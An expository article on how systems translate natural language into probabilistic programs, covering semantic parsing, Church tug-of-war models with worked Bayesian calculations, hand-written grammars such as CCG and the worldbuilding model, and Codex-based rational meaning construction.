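# Translating Natural Language into Probabilistic Programs for Interpretable Reasoning

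## Background: from sentences to programs with uncertainty

Some question-answering systems translate natural language into probabilistic programs. One component reads the text and writes a short program that specifies what is uncertain about a situation, what somebody has observed and what the user wants to know. A separate, general inference algorithm then computes the answer from the program, as a probability. In most recent systems, a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) writes the program; older systems used a hand-written grammar.

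Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, describe the approach as two functions applied in sequence. A "meaning function" maps sentences to program statements, and an "inference function" maps the finished program to probabilities over possible situations. They wanted to combine the strengths of language models and symbolic systems. The language models of 2023 handled almost any sentence, but could solve a problem and then fail on a trivially altered copy of it. Symbolic systems reasoned consistently, but only in narrow domains, because people had to build the mapping from sentences to symbols by hand or train it on specially annotated data. Another reason to separate translation from inference, which holds even if language models improve, is that a reader can at least try to check the program line by line, change a line and run it again.

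### Semantic parsing and program synthesis

Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal expression that a machine can execute or reason with. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, uses the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" The parser should turn it into

max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)).

A separate component, the executor, then looks up the set that "primes" stands for, {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, …}. It intersects that set with the numbers below 10, which leaves {2, 3, 5, 7}, and takes the largest member, 7. The parser doesn't need a list of primes. As Liang points out, one can understand the question without computing the answer. The expression is compositional, meaning its value follows from the values of its parts and the way they combine.

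Liang's toy grammar deliberately includes a bad rule that pairs the word "largest" with the function min. An expression built with that rule is well formed and runs, returning 2. This is a translation error because the program doesn't compute what the text means. A trained parser avoids such errors by scoring the rival translations. With a weight of +1 on the good rule and −1 on the bad one, Liang's scoring formula gives the correct translation a probability of 0.88 and the wrong one 0.12.

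The weights are learned from examples. At first, researchers paired each training sentence with its correct formal expression, which an expert had to write. Later they used only the sentence and its answer, which are much easier to collect. However, an expression for "the fourth prime number" also evaluates to 7, and a learner with only the answer to check against cannot tell it from the correct translation.

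Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a description, a set of examples or a test. It traditionally started from a formal specification in logic. The main difficulty is search, because very few of the vast number of possible programs meet the specification. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, observe that program synthesis is semantic parsing when the specification is written in natural language. The two fields had differed mostly in their targets, with semantic parsing producing database queries and logical formulas and program synthesis producing code, so the distinction matters little once a semantic parser produces code.

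Language models made this practical for general-purpose code. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) collected 974 small Python tasks, each with three test cases and most described in a single sentence. They sampled 80 programs per test task from each model and ran them all. Their largest model solved 59.6% of the tasks after seeing a few worked examples. Later models do much better, but some of the failures came from unclear task descriptions, which a better model does not fix. For example, one task asked for a function to "count the number of squares in a rectangle", which can mean several things. When the researchers rewrote the unclear descriptions, the success rate on 100 tasks that appear in both versions rose from 63% to 79%.

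They also tested whether the models could predict a program's output on a given input, and even the best models generally could not. A model of that generation could thus write a correct program but fail to predict its output, which is a fair argument for leaving the execution to an interpreter.

### World model, condition statement, query

Unlike Liang's expression about primes, most everyday questions don't have one right answer, because the text leaves things open. The target language for those questions has to represent uncertainty. A probabilistic program makes random choices, so each run produces one possible situation, and the program as a whole defines a probability distribution over situations. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition that adds two abilities to an ordinary programming language: drawing values at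 random and conditioning on observations. Nearly every language can already draw random values, so conditioning, together with an algorithm that carries it out, distinguishes a probabilistic programming language from an ordinary one.

Such a program has three parts. The world model specifies which things exist, how they vary and how they affect one another. A condition statement records an observation and rules out situations that conflict with it or makes them less likely. The query names the quantity whose probability the user wants. Wong and colleagues translate general knowledge into definitions in the world model, reports of what happened into condition statements, and questions into queries.

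In the notation of probability theory, write X for the unknown features of the situation and Y for the observations. The world model supplies the prior p(X), which is how probable each situation is before any evidence, and the likelihood p(Y | X), which is how probable the observations are in each situation. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over answers after the observations have come in:

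p(X | Y) = p(Y | X) · p(X) / p(Y).

Computing the denominator, p(Y), requires summing over every situation the world model allows, and for most sizable models no exact method can do this in reasonable time. The inference algorithms that come with a probabilistic language exist largely to avoid computing that sum.

There are dozens of probabilistic programming languages. BUGS and the more recent Stan come from statistics. Church, which dates from 2008, extends a dialect of LISP, and its descendant WebPPL builds on JavaScript. Gen lets programmers mix inference methods within one model. PyMC is a Python library, and ProbLog attaches probabilities to the facts and rules of a logic program. BUGS was designed to express only a restricted range of models, while *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought* (Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum) argues that Church can represent any probabilistic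 model that a computer could sample from. Inference in a language that general is not guaranteed to finish quickly.

### Two players and one match

Suppose that players A and B are each independently strong with probability 1/2 and otherwise weak. A strong player beats a weak one with probability 0.9, and two players of equal strength each win half the time. A has just beaten B. What is the probability that A is strong?

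Laid out as Goodman and colleagues lay out Church programs, with the definitions first, then the query and then the condition, the problem looks like this:

```
(query
  ;; world model
  (define strong (mem (lambda (player) (flip 0.5))))
  (define (beats x y)
    (flip (if (equal? (strong x) (strong y))
              0.5
              (if (strong x) 0.9 0.1))))
  ;; query
  (strong 'A)
  ;; condition statement
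  (beats 'A 'B))
```

Here "flip" returns true with the stated probability. The word "mem" stores the result for each player, so A does not change from strong to weak between lines.

With two players there are only four situations, and one can do the inference by hand.

| A | B | Probability beforehand | Chance that A wins | Product | Probability after "A beat B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | strong | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
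| strong | weak | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| weak | strong | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| weak | weak | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.5, which is the overall probability that A beats B. Dividing each product by 0.5 gives the last column. A is strong in the top two rows, so the probability that A is strong is now 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.7, up from 0.5 before the match. The probability that B is strong has fallen to 0.3.

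The world model is reusable. Suppose we add a third player C, drawn like the others, and a second condition statement, "B beat C". The probability that A is strong rises from 0.70 to about 0.74, even though A didn't play in that match, because the win over C makes B look better and A has beaten B. This update follows from the model's definitions, without a separate rule for indirect evidence.

### Rejection sampling and what it costs

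A computer can reach the same 0.7 without algebra by running the program many times and keeping only the runs that agree with the observations. This method is called rejection sampling, and Goodman and colleagues call it "guess-and-check". Each run draws a strength for A and one for B, then plays the match. The algorithm discards the run if B wins; otherwise it keeps the run and notes whether A was strong.

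Of 1,000 runs, about 250 fall in each row of the table. A wins about 125 of the runs in which both are strong, 225 of those in which only A is, 25 of those in which only B is, and 125 of those in which neither is. These 500 wins are the accepted runs, and A is strong in 350 of them, which gives 350/500 = 0.7. In an actual experiment with 500 accepted runs, the result would typically differ from this figure by about two percentage points.

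Discarded runs waste computation. Let p be the probability that a single run agrees with the observations, and E the average number of runs needed to get one that does. The first run is always necessary. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the algorithm then needs E more runs on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. In the two-player case p is 0.5, so the algorithm needs two runs on average for each one it accepts.

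The loop takes longer on average when the observation is less probable. Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation*, give the example of drawing a whole number from 1 to 180 and requiring it to be divisible by 2, 3 and 5. Only six numbers qualify, so p is 1/30 and the loop repeats about 30 times on average. It has no fixed time limit, but it eventually stops with probability one. *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2024), a statistics paper on trials whose design changes along the way, reports that in its simulations roughly one draw in 150 was acceptable when the trial selected a single subgroup, and the test took about 150 times as long as one without the condition.

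Accepted runs also become rarer as observations accumulate. If ten separate pairs of players each play one match, any particular set of ten winners has a probability of 1/1,024 under the two-player model, so the program must run about a thousand times on average for each accepted run.

The wording of a condition can affect a program's running time even more than the amount of data does. In *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, Staton considers a poll of 100 voters that splits 51 to 49. Assuming every true vote share was equally likely beforehand, he obtains a probability of 0.58 that the leading side will win. If the condition requires only that a simulated poll show 51 votes for that side, one run in 101 passes. If it requires the simulated answers to match the real ones in order, about one run in 10³¹ passes, and the program will never finish in practice. Both conditions give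 the same posterior because the order of the answers carries no information about the vote share, so a translation that uses the second condition is correct in meaning but produces a useless program.

Better algorithms avoid much of this waste. The table above uses exact enumeration, which works when there are few enough situations to list. Likelihood weighting, which van de Meent and colleagues explain, draws the two strengths but does not simulate the match. It weights each run by A's chance of winning, so no run is discarded. Other methods move step by step from one plausible situation to the next. Freer and colleagues use rejection sampling to define the right answer and do not intend it for practical use. A faster algorithm is correct to the extent that it agrees with that definition. Wong and colleagues did run rejection sampling in their demonstrations, choosing it as the simplest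 and least efficient option.

### What to ask of such a system

A system is interpretable by design if it computes its answer from a representation that people can read. An explanation after the fact is a separate account of why an opaque system may have answered as it did, produced after the system has answered. In systems that translate text into probabilistic programs, only the step from program to answer is interpretable by design. A language model usually does the translation, and experiments are needed to test whether readers understand the resulting programs.

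Somebody has to write the world model. In the two-player case, somebody decided that strength has two levels, that nobody has an off day, and that no match ends in a draw. None of these assumptions is in the sentence "A beat B", so a translator could render the sentence perfectly and still be using a bad model.

The answer depends on numbers that someone has to choose. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it from 0.7 to 0.65. Keeping 0.9 but assuming that only one player in ten is strong gives a probability of just 0.17 that A is strong after the same victory. This change of prior moves the answer much further than the match result did.

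The translation also has to be checked. Allamanis and colleagues note that code is brittle, since swapping two arguments of a function can drastically change its meaning. If the arguments in the condition statement are swapped to "(beats 'B 'A)", the program returns 0.3. If the word "mem" is left out, it returns 0.5, because the query then tosses a new coin for A, independent of the match. Both faulty programs run without an error message and return a plausible probability. Austin and colleagues could catch a wrong Python function with three test cases, but a probability can be tested this way only if someone has already worked out the right value by other means. Otherwise, a person or another program has to compare the code with the text.

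## Hand-written grammars that build meaning word by word

A translation is easier to compare with its text when the translator records which word produced which part of the result. Semantic parsers built on hand-written grammars do this automatically. Their lexicon gives each word a syntactic type, which specifies what the word can combine with, and a small function, which is the word's meaning. The parser combines neighbouring words step by step until a single expression covers the whole sentence. Anyone who knows the notation can check these steps, which are called the derivation.

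### Deriving "Utah borders Idaho"

Combinatory categorial grammar builds complex syntactic types from a few basic ones, such as NP for a noun phrase and S for a sentence. A string of type A/B becomes an A when a B follows it, and a string of type A\B becomes an A when a B precedes it. *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (Zettlemoyer and Collins, 2005) introduces the grammar with a lexicon of three words:

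```
Utah      NP            utah
Idaho     NP            idaho
borders   (S\NP)/NP     λx.λy.borders(y, x)
```

The symbol λ marks the input of a function, so the meaning of "borders" is a function that takes one thing, x, then another, y, and returns the statement that y borders x. The derivation has two steps:

```
borders Idaho         S\NP    λy.borders(y, idaho)
Utah borders Idaho    S       borders(utah, idaho)
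```

The verb first combines with the noun phrase to its right. The parser removes "/NP" from the verb's type and replaces x with idaho. The result, "borders Idaho", is a sentence that still lacks a subject on its left. "Utah" then supplies the subject and replaces y. The string "Utah Idaho borders" has no derivation under these two rules because nothing follows the verb.

The same procedure handles nested questions. "What states border Texas" becomes λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas), which picks out everything that is a state and borders Texas. In "What states border the state that borders the most states", the constant texas gives way to a longer expression:

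λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x, argmax(λy.state(y), λy.count(λz.state(z) ∧ borders(y, z)))).

The argmax part means "the state that borders the most states". A reader can check it separately and then check the rest as if it were the question about Texas.

A derivation also helps locate errors. If the entry for "beat" had x and y swapped, "A beat B" would become beats(B, A), the condition that changed 0.7 to 0.3 in the two-player example. The final expression shows only that something is wrong, but the derivation lets a reader trace the error to a single lexical entry. Correcting that entry fixes the error in every sentence that uses the verb.

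### Learning the lexicon from geography questions

Writing a lexicon by hand is slow. Zettlemoyer and Collins wrote the grammar's combination rules and a small starting lexicon, which contained the names of the US states and general words such as "what". An algorithm learned the remaining entries. In the Stanford lecture *From utterances to logical forms*, MacCartney (2014) credits their work with starting the "modern era" of semantic parsing.

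The training data consisted of questions paired with their logical expressions. Nobody had marked which word corresponded to which part of an expression, so the algorithm had to work out the derivations. It first uses ten hand-written templates to turn pieces of the logical expression into possible word meanings. For example, a constant yields a noun phrase, and a two-place relation yields a transitive verb with its arguments in either order. The algorithm then pairs every string of words in the question with each of these meanings, which produces many wrong entries along with the sensible ones, such as "borders" as a name for Idaho.

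Next it prunes the candidate entries by parsing each training question with all of them, finding the most probable derivation that ends in the correct expression, and keeping only the entries that derivation uses. It then re-estimates the weight of each remaining entry and repeats the process. On the geography questions, this reduced the average number of candidate entries per training example from 393.8 to 5.1.

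The weights resolve ambiguity, such as whether "New York" means the city or the state, as they do in Liang's example of "largest". The surviving entries are also readable. In one run, the learned entry for "the longest" takes a set and returns the member with the greatest length.

The main test used Geo880, a set of 880 questions to a database of US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. A translation counted as correct only if the whole logical expression was right. The system got 96.25% of the questions it parsed right (precision) and 79.29% of all test questions right (recall). It therefore translated about 79% of the questions correctly and 3% wrongly, and found no derivation for the remaining 18%. On questions to a database of job listings, precision was 97.36% and recall was again 79.29%. An earlier system, COCKTAIL, had a precision of 89.92% and a recall of 79.40% on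 the geography questions. The comparison is rough because COCKTAIL started with a much richer lexicon and its developers tested it by cross-validation.

So most failures were visible, because the user got no answer instead of a wrong one. The cause was often a construction that the templates did not cover. In "Through which states does the Mississippi run", "through" has moved to the front, and no template produced an entry that let "run" combine with it there.

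### A sentence as a condition

A database either lists Utah and Idaho as neighbours or does not, so the expression borders(utah, idaho) is simply true or false. Goodman and Lassiter (2014), in *Probabilistic Semantics and Pragmatics*, wanted to handle sentences about situations that the listener knows only in part. They kept the traditional idea that a sentence is true or false in each possible situation, but let a Church program generate the situations, each with a probability. To understand a sentence is then to condition the program on its being true. Their "literal listener" has the same three parts as the program for the two players:

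```
(define (literal-listener utterance QUD)
  (query
    ... theory ...
    (eval QUD)
    (eval (meaning utterance))))
```

The theory is the hand-written world model, and QUD ("question under discussion") is the query. The last line translates the sentence and uses the result as a condition statement.

Goodman and Lassiter illustrate this with a small fragment of English about tug-of-war. The entry for "won" is a function that takes a match, then a team, and checks whether the team equals (winner match), where "winner" is a function in the world model. "Team 1 won Match 1" therefore becomes (equal? 'team1 (winner 'match1)). The lexicon doesn't need to cover strength or effort, because the world model already connects winning to both. A listener who hears that Jane's team beat Bob's raises her estimate of Jane's strength. If she then hears "Bob is the weakest player", she lowers the estimate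 back towards its starting point, because beating Bob is no longer impressive.

There is a good reason to treat a sentence as a constraint on situations and compute probabilities in the world model: the probabilities of separate sentences can't generally be multiplied together. Suppose "Jack is strong" has probability 0.2 and "Bob is strong" has probability 0.3. The probability that both men are strong is 0.06 only if their strengths are independent. In the tug-of-war model they are not, because learning that one man is strong raises the expected strength of men in general.

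This scheme treats the derivation as uncertain. The program splits a sentence at random, looks up the words and applies one part to the other, sometimes after a random adjustment that lets a subject combine with its verb. Most combinations make no sense and return an error. Conditioning on the sentence being true discards these combinations, along with the situations in which the sentence is false. Word order needs further rules, which Goodman and Lassiter assume but don't write out. Without them, "Bob beat Jane" could also mean that Jane won.

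Background knowledge can therefore favour one reading over another. "Most players played in some match" can mean that most players played at least once, perhaps in different matches, or that most of them played in the same match. In the model, teams have between one and six members, and the same-match reading requires at least four. With ten matches, the listener prefers the first reading because it is true in many more of the simulated situations. With only one match, the two readings are equivalent, and the listener instead concludes that the teams must be large.

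### Speakers, listeners and vague words

Literal meaning leaves out much of what people infer. "Jane played in some match" is literally true if she played in all of them, yet listeners usually conclude that she did not. Goodman and Lassiter explain this with a second listener, who asks why the speaker chose those words. The speaker in turn chooses words by imagining how the literal listener would interpret them:

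P(utterance | answer) ∝ P(utterance) · P_literal(answer | utterance)^α.

The first factor makes long or unusual utterances less likely. The exponent α controls how strongly the speaker prefers the most informative one.

A simplified version of their example can be worked by hand. Suppose there were three matches, and Jane is equally likely to have played in zero, one, two or three. The speaker can say "no", "some" or "every" and has no built-in preference among them. After "some", the literal listener gives probability 1/3 to each of one, two and three matches. After "every", it gives probability 1 to three. With α = 1, a speaker who knows that Jane played in all three says "every" three times as often as "some", so the probability of "some" is 1/4. If Jane played in one or two matches, "some" is the only true option, so the speaker always says it. After hearing "some", the second listener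 therefore weighs one, two and three matches as 1 : 1 : 1/4, and the probability of three drops from 1/3 to 1/9. With α = 5, the value that Goodman and Lassiter use, it drops to about 0.002.

Vague words need one more variable. In this model, "Bob is strong" means that Bob's strength is at least θ, an unstated threshold. If the literal listener has to guess both θ and Bob's strength, she settles on a very low θ, because a low threshold makes the sentence true of nearly everyone. She therefore learns almost nothing about Bob.

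The solution is to let the second listener guess the threshold, on the assumption that the speaker knows it. In the notation of Linglib, an online library of linguistic models, with s for Bob's strength and u for the utterance, the inference is

P(s, θ | u) ∝ P_speaker(u | s, θ) · P(s) · P(θ).

A very low θ is now improbable, because a speaker has little reason to say something that is true of everyone. A very high θ is improbable too, since Bob would rarely exceed it. In Goodman and Lassiter's simulation, the listener's final estimate of Bob's strength is roughly one standard deviation above average. The same definition gives different thresholds for a strong boy and a strong wall, because expectations about boys and walls differ.

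The threshold stays uncertain, which accounts for borderline cases. In the simulation, a player with strength 3 has about an even chance of counting as strong. This uncertainty also explains why it sounds odd to say that Bill is strong at 4.5 but Mary is not at 4.4, since the threshold is very unlikely to fall in such a small gap.

In earlier experiments that the chapter summarises, Frank and Goodman tested the speaker-listener model on games in which one person picks out an object with a word such as "blue" or "square". The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at around 0.99. The experiments support the account of how listeners reason, but they used a few objects and one-word descriptions, so they do not test translation of ordinary text.

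The vague-word example also shows that someone inspecting such a program can't predict its conclusions from the word entries alone. The position of one line of code determines whether the literal or the second listener guesses θ, while the entry for "strong" stays the same. Moving that line changes whether the listener learns almost nothing from the sentence or learns that Bob is well above average. Goodman and Lassiter regard the right placement as an empirical question to settle case by case.

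### The Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model

In the tug-of-war fragment, people wrote the world model before processing any sentences. In *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding*, Saparov and Mitchell (2021) instead build it from the text. Their Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model is fully symbolic and designed to be interpretable, with sentence meanings, acquired facts and reasoning steps all expressed in one formal language, higher-order logic.

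The model assumes that sentences arise in three steps. It starts with a theory T, a collection of axioms about the world. It then uses the axioms to build a proof π, whose conclusion is the logical form x. Finally, the grammar turns x into a sentence y. To read, the algorithm reverses this process, using only the sentences to look for logical forms, proofs and a theory that would explain them. Every axiom is true within its theory, so the uncertainty is about which theory is right. In a Church program for tug-of-war, by contrast, the world model itself makes random choices.

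The prior p(T) favours small theories. The i-th axiom is newly generated with probability α/(α + i − 1) and otherwise repeats an earlier one. Saparov and Mitchell set α = 0.1, so the tenth axiom is newly generated only about 1% of the time. The prior also makes it unlikely that one entity has many names, and it excludes contradictory theories. For example, a theory with exactly eight planets cannot also imply that nine different things are planets. Saparov and Mitchell set all these parameters by hand.

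Finding the theory is a matter of abduction, which means working backwards from observations to assumptions that would explain them. Given "Bob is a mammal", the algorithm can add that statement as an axiom. It can also derive it from "Bob is a cat" and "every cat is a mammal", which may need no new axioms if other sentences have already led to those two. The algorithm starts from any valid explanation and repeatedly proposes a change, such as replacing a bare fact with an application of a general rule. It accepts the change with a probability given by the ratio

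[p(T′) / p(T)] · [p(π′ | T′) / p(π | T)] · [g(back) / g(forward)],

or with certainty if the ratio exceeds 1. T′ and π′ are the proposed theory and proofs, and g is the probability of proposing the change in each direction. This is the Metropolis–Hastings method. Its advantage here is that the total probability of all consistent theories, which nobody can compute, appears in both p(T′) and p(T) and cancels.

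Saparov and Mitchell wrote the grammar's rules for English phrases by hand, such as one that combines an adjective phrase and a noun phrase into a larger noun phrase. The parser learned word meanings and rule probabilities from just 55 labelled sentences, mostly about astronomy, and a list of 122 nouns, adjectives and verbs. Word forms came from Wiktionary.

The parser proposes several logical forms for a sentence, and the reasoning component works out how probable each is, given the theory so far. The system therefore infers the parse and the state of the world together. For example, "has" means different things in "a state has a city" and "a state has an area", and the reasoning component can use facts from earlier sentences to choose between them. For a name like "Alex", the parser only requires that somebody has that name, and the reasoning component identifies the person.

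### Two tests of the worldbuilding model

Saparov and Mitchell first tested their algorithm on 5,270 questions from ProofWriter, a set of short logic puzzles generated from templates. The algorithm estimates the probability of the query and of its negation, and returns "unknown" unless one is far larger. It answered every question correctly under intuitionistic logic and 93.43% of them under classical logic. Two versions of ProofWriter's neural system, trained on other parts of the dataset, scored 91.99% and 98.82%.

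In one of the puzzles, the switch is on. The circuit is complete if it has the switch and the switch is on, and it is also complete if it does not have the switch. The question is whether the circuit is complete. Under classical logic the answer is yes, since the circuit either has the switch or lacks it. Intuitionistic logic does not assume that one of the two must hold, so the answer is "unknown", and the dataset's labels follow intuitionistic logic. The 100% score therefore shows that the parser could handle template sentences and that the logic matched the labels. Saparov and Mitchell consider classical logic the better default for real tasks. They could change the logic and see the effect because it is an explicit part of the system.

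"Far larger" meant a difference of 2,000 in log probability. Saparov and Mitchell chose that figure because "Bill is a bird" and "Bill is not a bird" can both be true of two different Bills, and they had set the prior so that a shared name lowers the log probability by 2,000. With such an extreme setting, the probabilities mainly separated true, false and unknown rather than expressing degrees of belief.

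The harder test, FictionalGeoQA, has 600 questions, each with a paragraph of facts about invented places. Two thirds of the sentences come from Simple English Wikipedia, with the place names replaced. One paragraph gives the lengths of three rivers, adds that every river shorter than 400 kilometres is not major, and asks which rivers are not major. Results were much lower:

| System | All questions | Definitions such as "major river" | Negation | Counting |
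|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding model | 43.1% | 33.3% | 23.5% | 0% |
| UnifiedQA, a neural question-answering system | 33.8% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Boxer, a wide-coverage parser, with a theorem prover | 9.7% | 12.0% | 15.7% | 0% |

The model's clearest advantage was on questions that depend on a definition given in the text. UnifiedQA dates from 2020, so the gap doesn't show how the model would compare with current language models. When Saparov and Mitchell replaced the model's reasoning component with standard theorem provers, accuracy fell to 9.0% at best. A theorem prover has to find a proof from fixed axioms, and for almost all the questions the number of possibilities became unmanageable. Abduction is easier because the algorithm may add an axiom when it needs one.

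### Visible derivations and narrow coverage

With these grammars, a reader can trace each part of a logical expression back to the words that produced it. In the worldbuilding model, the reader can also see which axioms the system adopted to explain a sentence and how the sentence follows from them. A language model that writes a whole program at once provides no such record, so even if the program is readable, the reader has to work out which words led to which line.

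Readability has limits here too. For "Alex wrote a book", the worldbuilding parser produces

∃a(name(a) = "Alex" ∧ ∃b(book(b) ∧ ∃w(write(w) ∧ arg1(w) = a ∧ arg2(w) = b))).

In words, there is something named Alex, there is a book, and there is a writing event with Alex as its author and the book as its object. A logician can check this quickly, but most users could not. Saparov and Mitchell call their model inherently interpretable, but both of their experiments measure accuracy without involving human readers.

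Coverage stayed narrow because someone had to anticipate every construction. The 2005 system failed on questions with a displaced "through", which involve wh-movement. Sixteen years later, Saparov and Mitchell still listed wh-movement among the phenomena their grammar lacked. Their grammar also did not handle spelling mistakes or grammatical errors. They had written FictionalGeoQA so that each sentence made sense alone, without pronouns referring to earlier sentences, but their parser's coverage was still only 79.8%. Rules for English carry over to new subjects with little change, but Saparov and Mitchell found it tedious to write rules that were general enough.

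Wider coverage alone did not solve the problem. Boxer covered 100% of the same dataset, but it often represented a question differently from the sentences containing its answer, so the theorem prover could not connect them. Reasoning was also a bottleneck. The worldbuilding algorithm handled paragraphs of more than 100 sentences, but it checked each new axiom against the entire theory, and many of its proposed changes were irrelevant to the question. Wong and colleagues later kept the idea of a sentence as a condition in a probabilistic program but used a language model to do the translation.

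## A conversation about tug-of-war translated by a language model

Wong and colleagues replaced the hand-written grammar with Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on source code, and used Church for inference. They call the approach rational meaning construction. They treat a sentence's meaning as a distribution over pieces of code, because more than one piece may be a fair translation. Their main demonstration uses tug-of-war, which is also the game in Goodman and Lassiter's fragment of English.

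### The world model and the prompt

For this demonstration, people still wrote the world model. The version below leaves out their comments and puts a player's effort in a match into a function of its own, "pull":

```
(define strength (mem (lambda (player) (gaussian 50 20))))
(define laziness (mem (lambda (player) (uniform 0 1))))

(define (pull player)
  (* (strength player)
     (if (flip (laziness player)) 0.5 1)))

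(define (team-strength team) (sum (map pull team)))

(define (won-against team-1 team-2)
  (> (team-strength team-1) (team-strength team-2)))
```

Each player's strength comes from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, so about two thirds of players fall between 30 and 70. Laziness is the probability that a player slacks in any one match, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. A player who slacks pulls with half strength, and the team with the larger total wins. Strength and laziness stay fixed for the whole tournament, but "flip" runs again in every match, so even a lazy player sometimes pulls with full strength.

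The prompt for Codex consists of the original program with its comments, a few example translations and, on the last line, the new sentence. Codex continues the text, and the continuation is the translation. Three of the examples are:

```
;; Condition: John and Mary won against Tom and Sue.
(condition (won-against '(john mary) '(tom sue)))

;; Query: If Mary played against Tom, who would win?
(query (won-against '(mary) '(tom)))

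;; Condition: Sue is very strong.
(condition (> (strength 'sue) 75))
```

There are only seven example sentences, whereas Zettlemoyer and Collins trained their parser on 600 geography questions. Codex could work with so few because it had already learned from a vast amount of text and code. The user still has to label each new sentence as a condition or a query.

Even people who know Church well make mistakes in it. In the paper's printed appendix, a misplaced bracket in the example for "a couple of the players are stronger than John" passes the number 2 to the counting function instead of to the comparison. Wong and colleagues refer readers to an online repository for corrected code.

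### From three match reports to 23.90%

The players share their first names with several of the paper's authors. A friend reports that Josh won against Lio and then claimed victory against Alex, and adds: "Even working as a team, Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh!" In Church, the three reports amount to

```
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(lio)))
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(alex)))
(condition (not (won-against '(lio alex) '(josh))))
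```

A hand-written lexicon would need separate entries for "claim victory" and "could not beat". Codex mapped such phrases to the same function, which was defined in its prompt. It also kept the negation in the third sentence. The translation lost one detail: "even working as a team" suggests that Lio and Alex pulled together well. No translation into this world model could have kept that detail, because the model has no variable for coordination.

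The user then asks about Gabe, a newcomer with no record. Church collects 1,000 simulated tournaments that agree with all three reports and plays a match between Gabe and Josh in each. Gabe wins 23.90% of them. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a second run could easily return 22% or 25%. Josh's expected strength is a little under 70, less than one standard deviation above average. His three wins don't raise it further, partly because his opponents may have been slacking.

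### What Josh's laziness implies about Gabe

The friend now adds that Gabe beat Josh in the fourth round, "in a huge upset". Gabe may be strong, or Josh may have slacked off. Wong and colleagues continued the story in two ways, saying either that Josh has a propensity to slack off or that he is rarely lazy. Codex translated each remark into a condition on Josh's laziness. The first remark lowered the estimate of Gabe's strength, and the second raised it.

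A simplified case shows why. Suppose that Josh's strength is known to be 70, so he pulls with 70 or, when slacking, with 35. Gabe always makes a full effort, and his strength has the usual mean of 50 and standard deviation of 20. It exceeds 35 with probability 0.773 and 70 with probability 0.159. If Josh slacks with probability ℓ, Bayes' rule gives

P(Josh slacked | Gabe won) = 0.773ℓ / (0.773ℓ + 0.159(1 − ℓ)).

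Gabe's expected strength would be 57.8 if he beat Josh when Josh was slacking, and 80.5 if he beat Josh when Josh was trying. The overall estimate is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each case.

| Josh's laziness (ℓ) | Probability that he slacked in this match | Gabe's expected strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 72.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 61.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 58.3 |

The estimate of Gabe's strength rises from 50 in every row, by 22 points if Josh is rarely lazy and by only 8 if he usually is. The link between Josh's laziness and Gabe's strength follows from the definition of "won-against". In the full model, Josh's strength is also uncertain, so his defeat lowers the estimate of his strength too.

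### Numbers for vague words

In a longer dialogue, students and faculty form teams. Codex translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9, and "several of the faculty" as at least three people. The sentences contain none of these numbers, but the prompt offered some guidance. A comment in it gives 50 as about average, and its examples put "very strong" above 75 and "a couple" at two or more. The threshold of 60 for "pretty strong" falls between 50 and 75, so the result partly reflects choices that people made in the prompt.

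Goodman and Lassiter's listener model infers the threshold for "strong" from the speaker's likely reasons for using the word. Codex generates a threshold in one step, from patterns in its training data. Wong and colleagues call this amortized inference, because work done during training replaces a new calculation for each sentence. This is much faster, but it makes the threshold a hard cut-off: once the program contains "strength above 60", a strength of 59 is impossible, whereas Goodman and Lassiter's threshold stays uncertain.

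The choice of cut-off moderately affects the estimate. With the cut-off at 60, about 31% of players count as pretty strong, and their average strength is 73. A cut-off of 55 would give an average of 69, and one of 65 would give 77.

The choice of threshold can have a much larger effect on the running time. If "real slackers" means players with a laziness above 0.9, fewer than one in a hundred simulated tournaments has three or more of them on a team of five. With a threshold of 0.7, about one in six does. Rejection sampling would therefore need roughly twenty times as many runs for the stricter reading, although both readings are reasonable.

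Codex also doesn't always produce the same number. In a demonstration with objects on a table, Wong and colleagues sampled several translations of "most" at a setting that makes the output more varied. One version required more than half of the objects and another more than 80%. A program built from a single translation computes its posterior as if the number were certain. Translating the sentence several times and averaging the answers would partly fix this.

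Stored patterns are least reliable when the context is unusual. Wong and colleagues give the example of "Sally has many mugs", where Sally is a porcelain wholesaler with thousands of them in a warehouse. They don't expect a language model to have a stored threshold for "many" in that case, and suggest combining the model's guesses with explicit inference.

### A world model written sentence by sentence

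Wong and colleagues also had Codex write the tug-of-war model itself, from an explanation for someone who has never heard of the game. The prompt contained one complete world model, about illness. It included the share of people with lung cancer, a cold, stomach flu or tuberculosis, and the chance that each except stomach flu causes a cough. After a comment marking the start of an unrelated model, Codex received the explanation of tug-of-war one sentence at a time.

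Some of the sentences introduce new random variables. From the statement that "each person has a percentage of the time that they are lazy", Codex wrote

```
(define laziness (mem (lambda (person) (uniform 0 1))))
```

Other sentences define something in terms of what the program already contains. For example, whether one team beats another depends on which team pulls harder in that match. The finished program had the same structure as the hand-written one.

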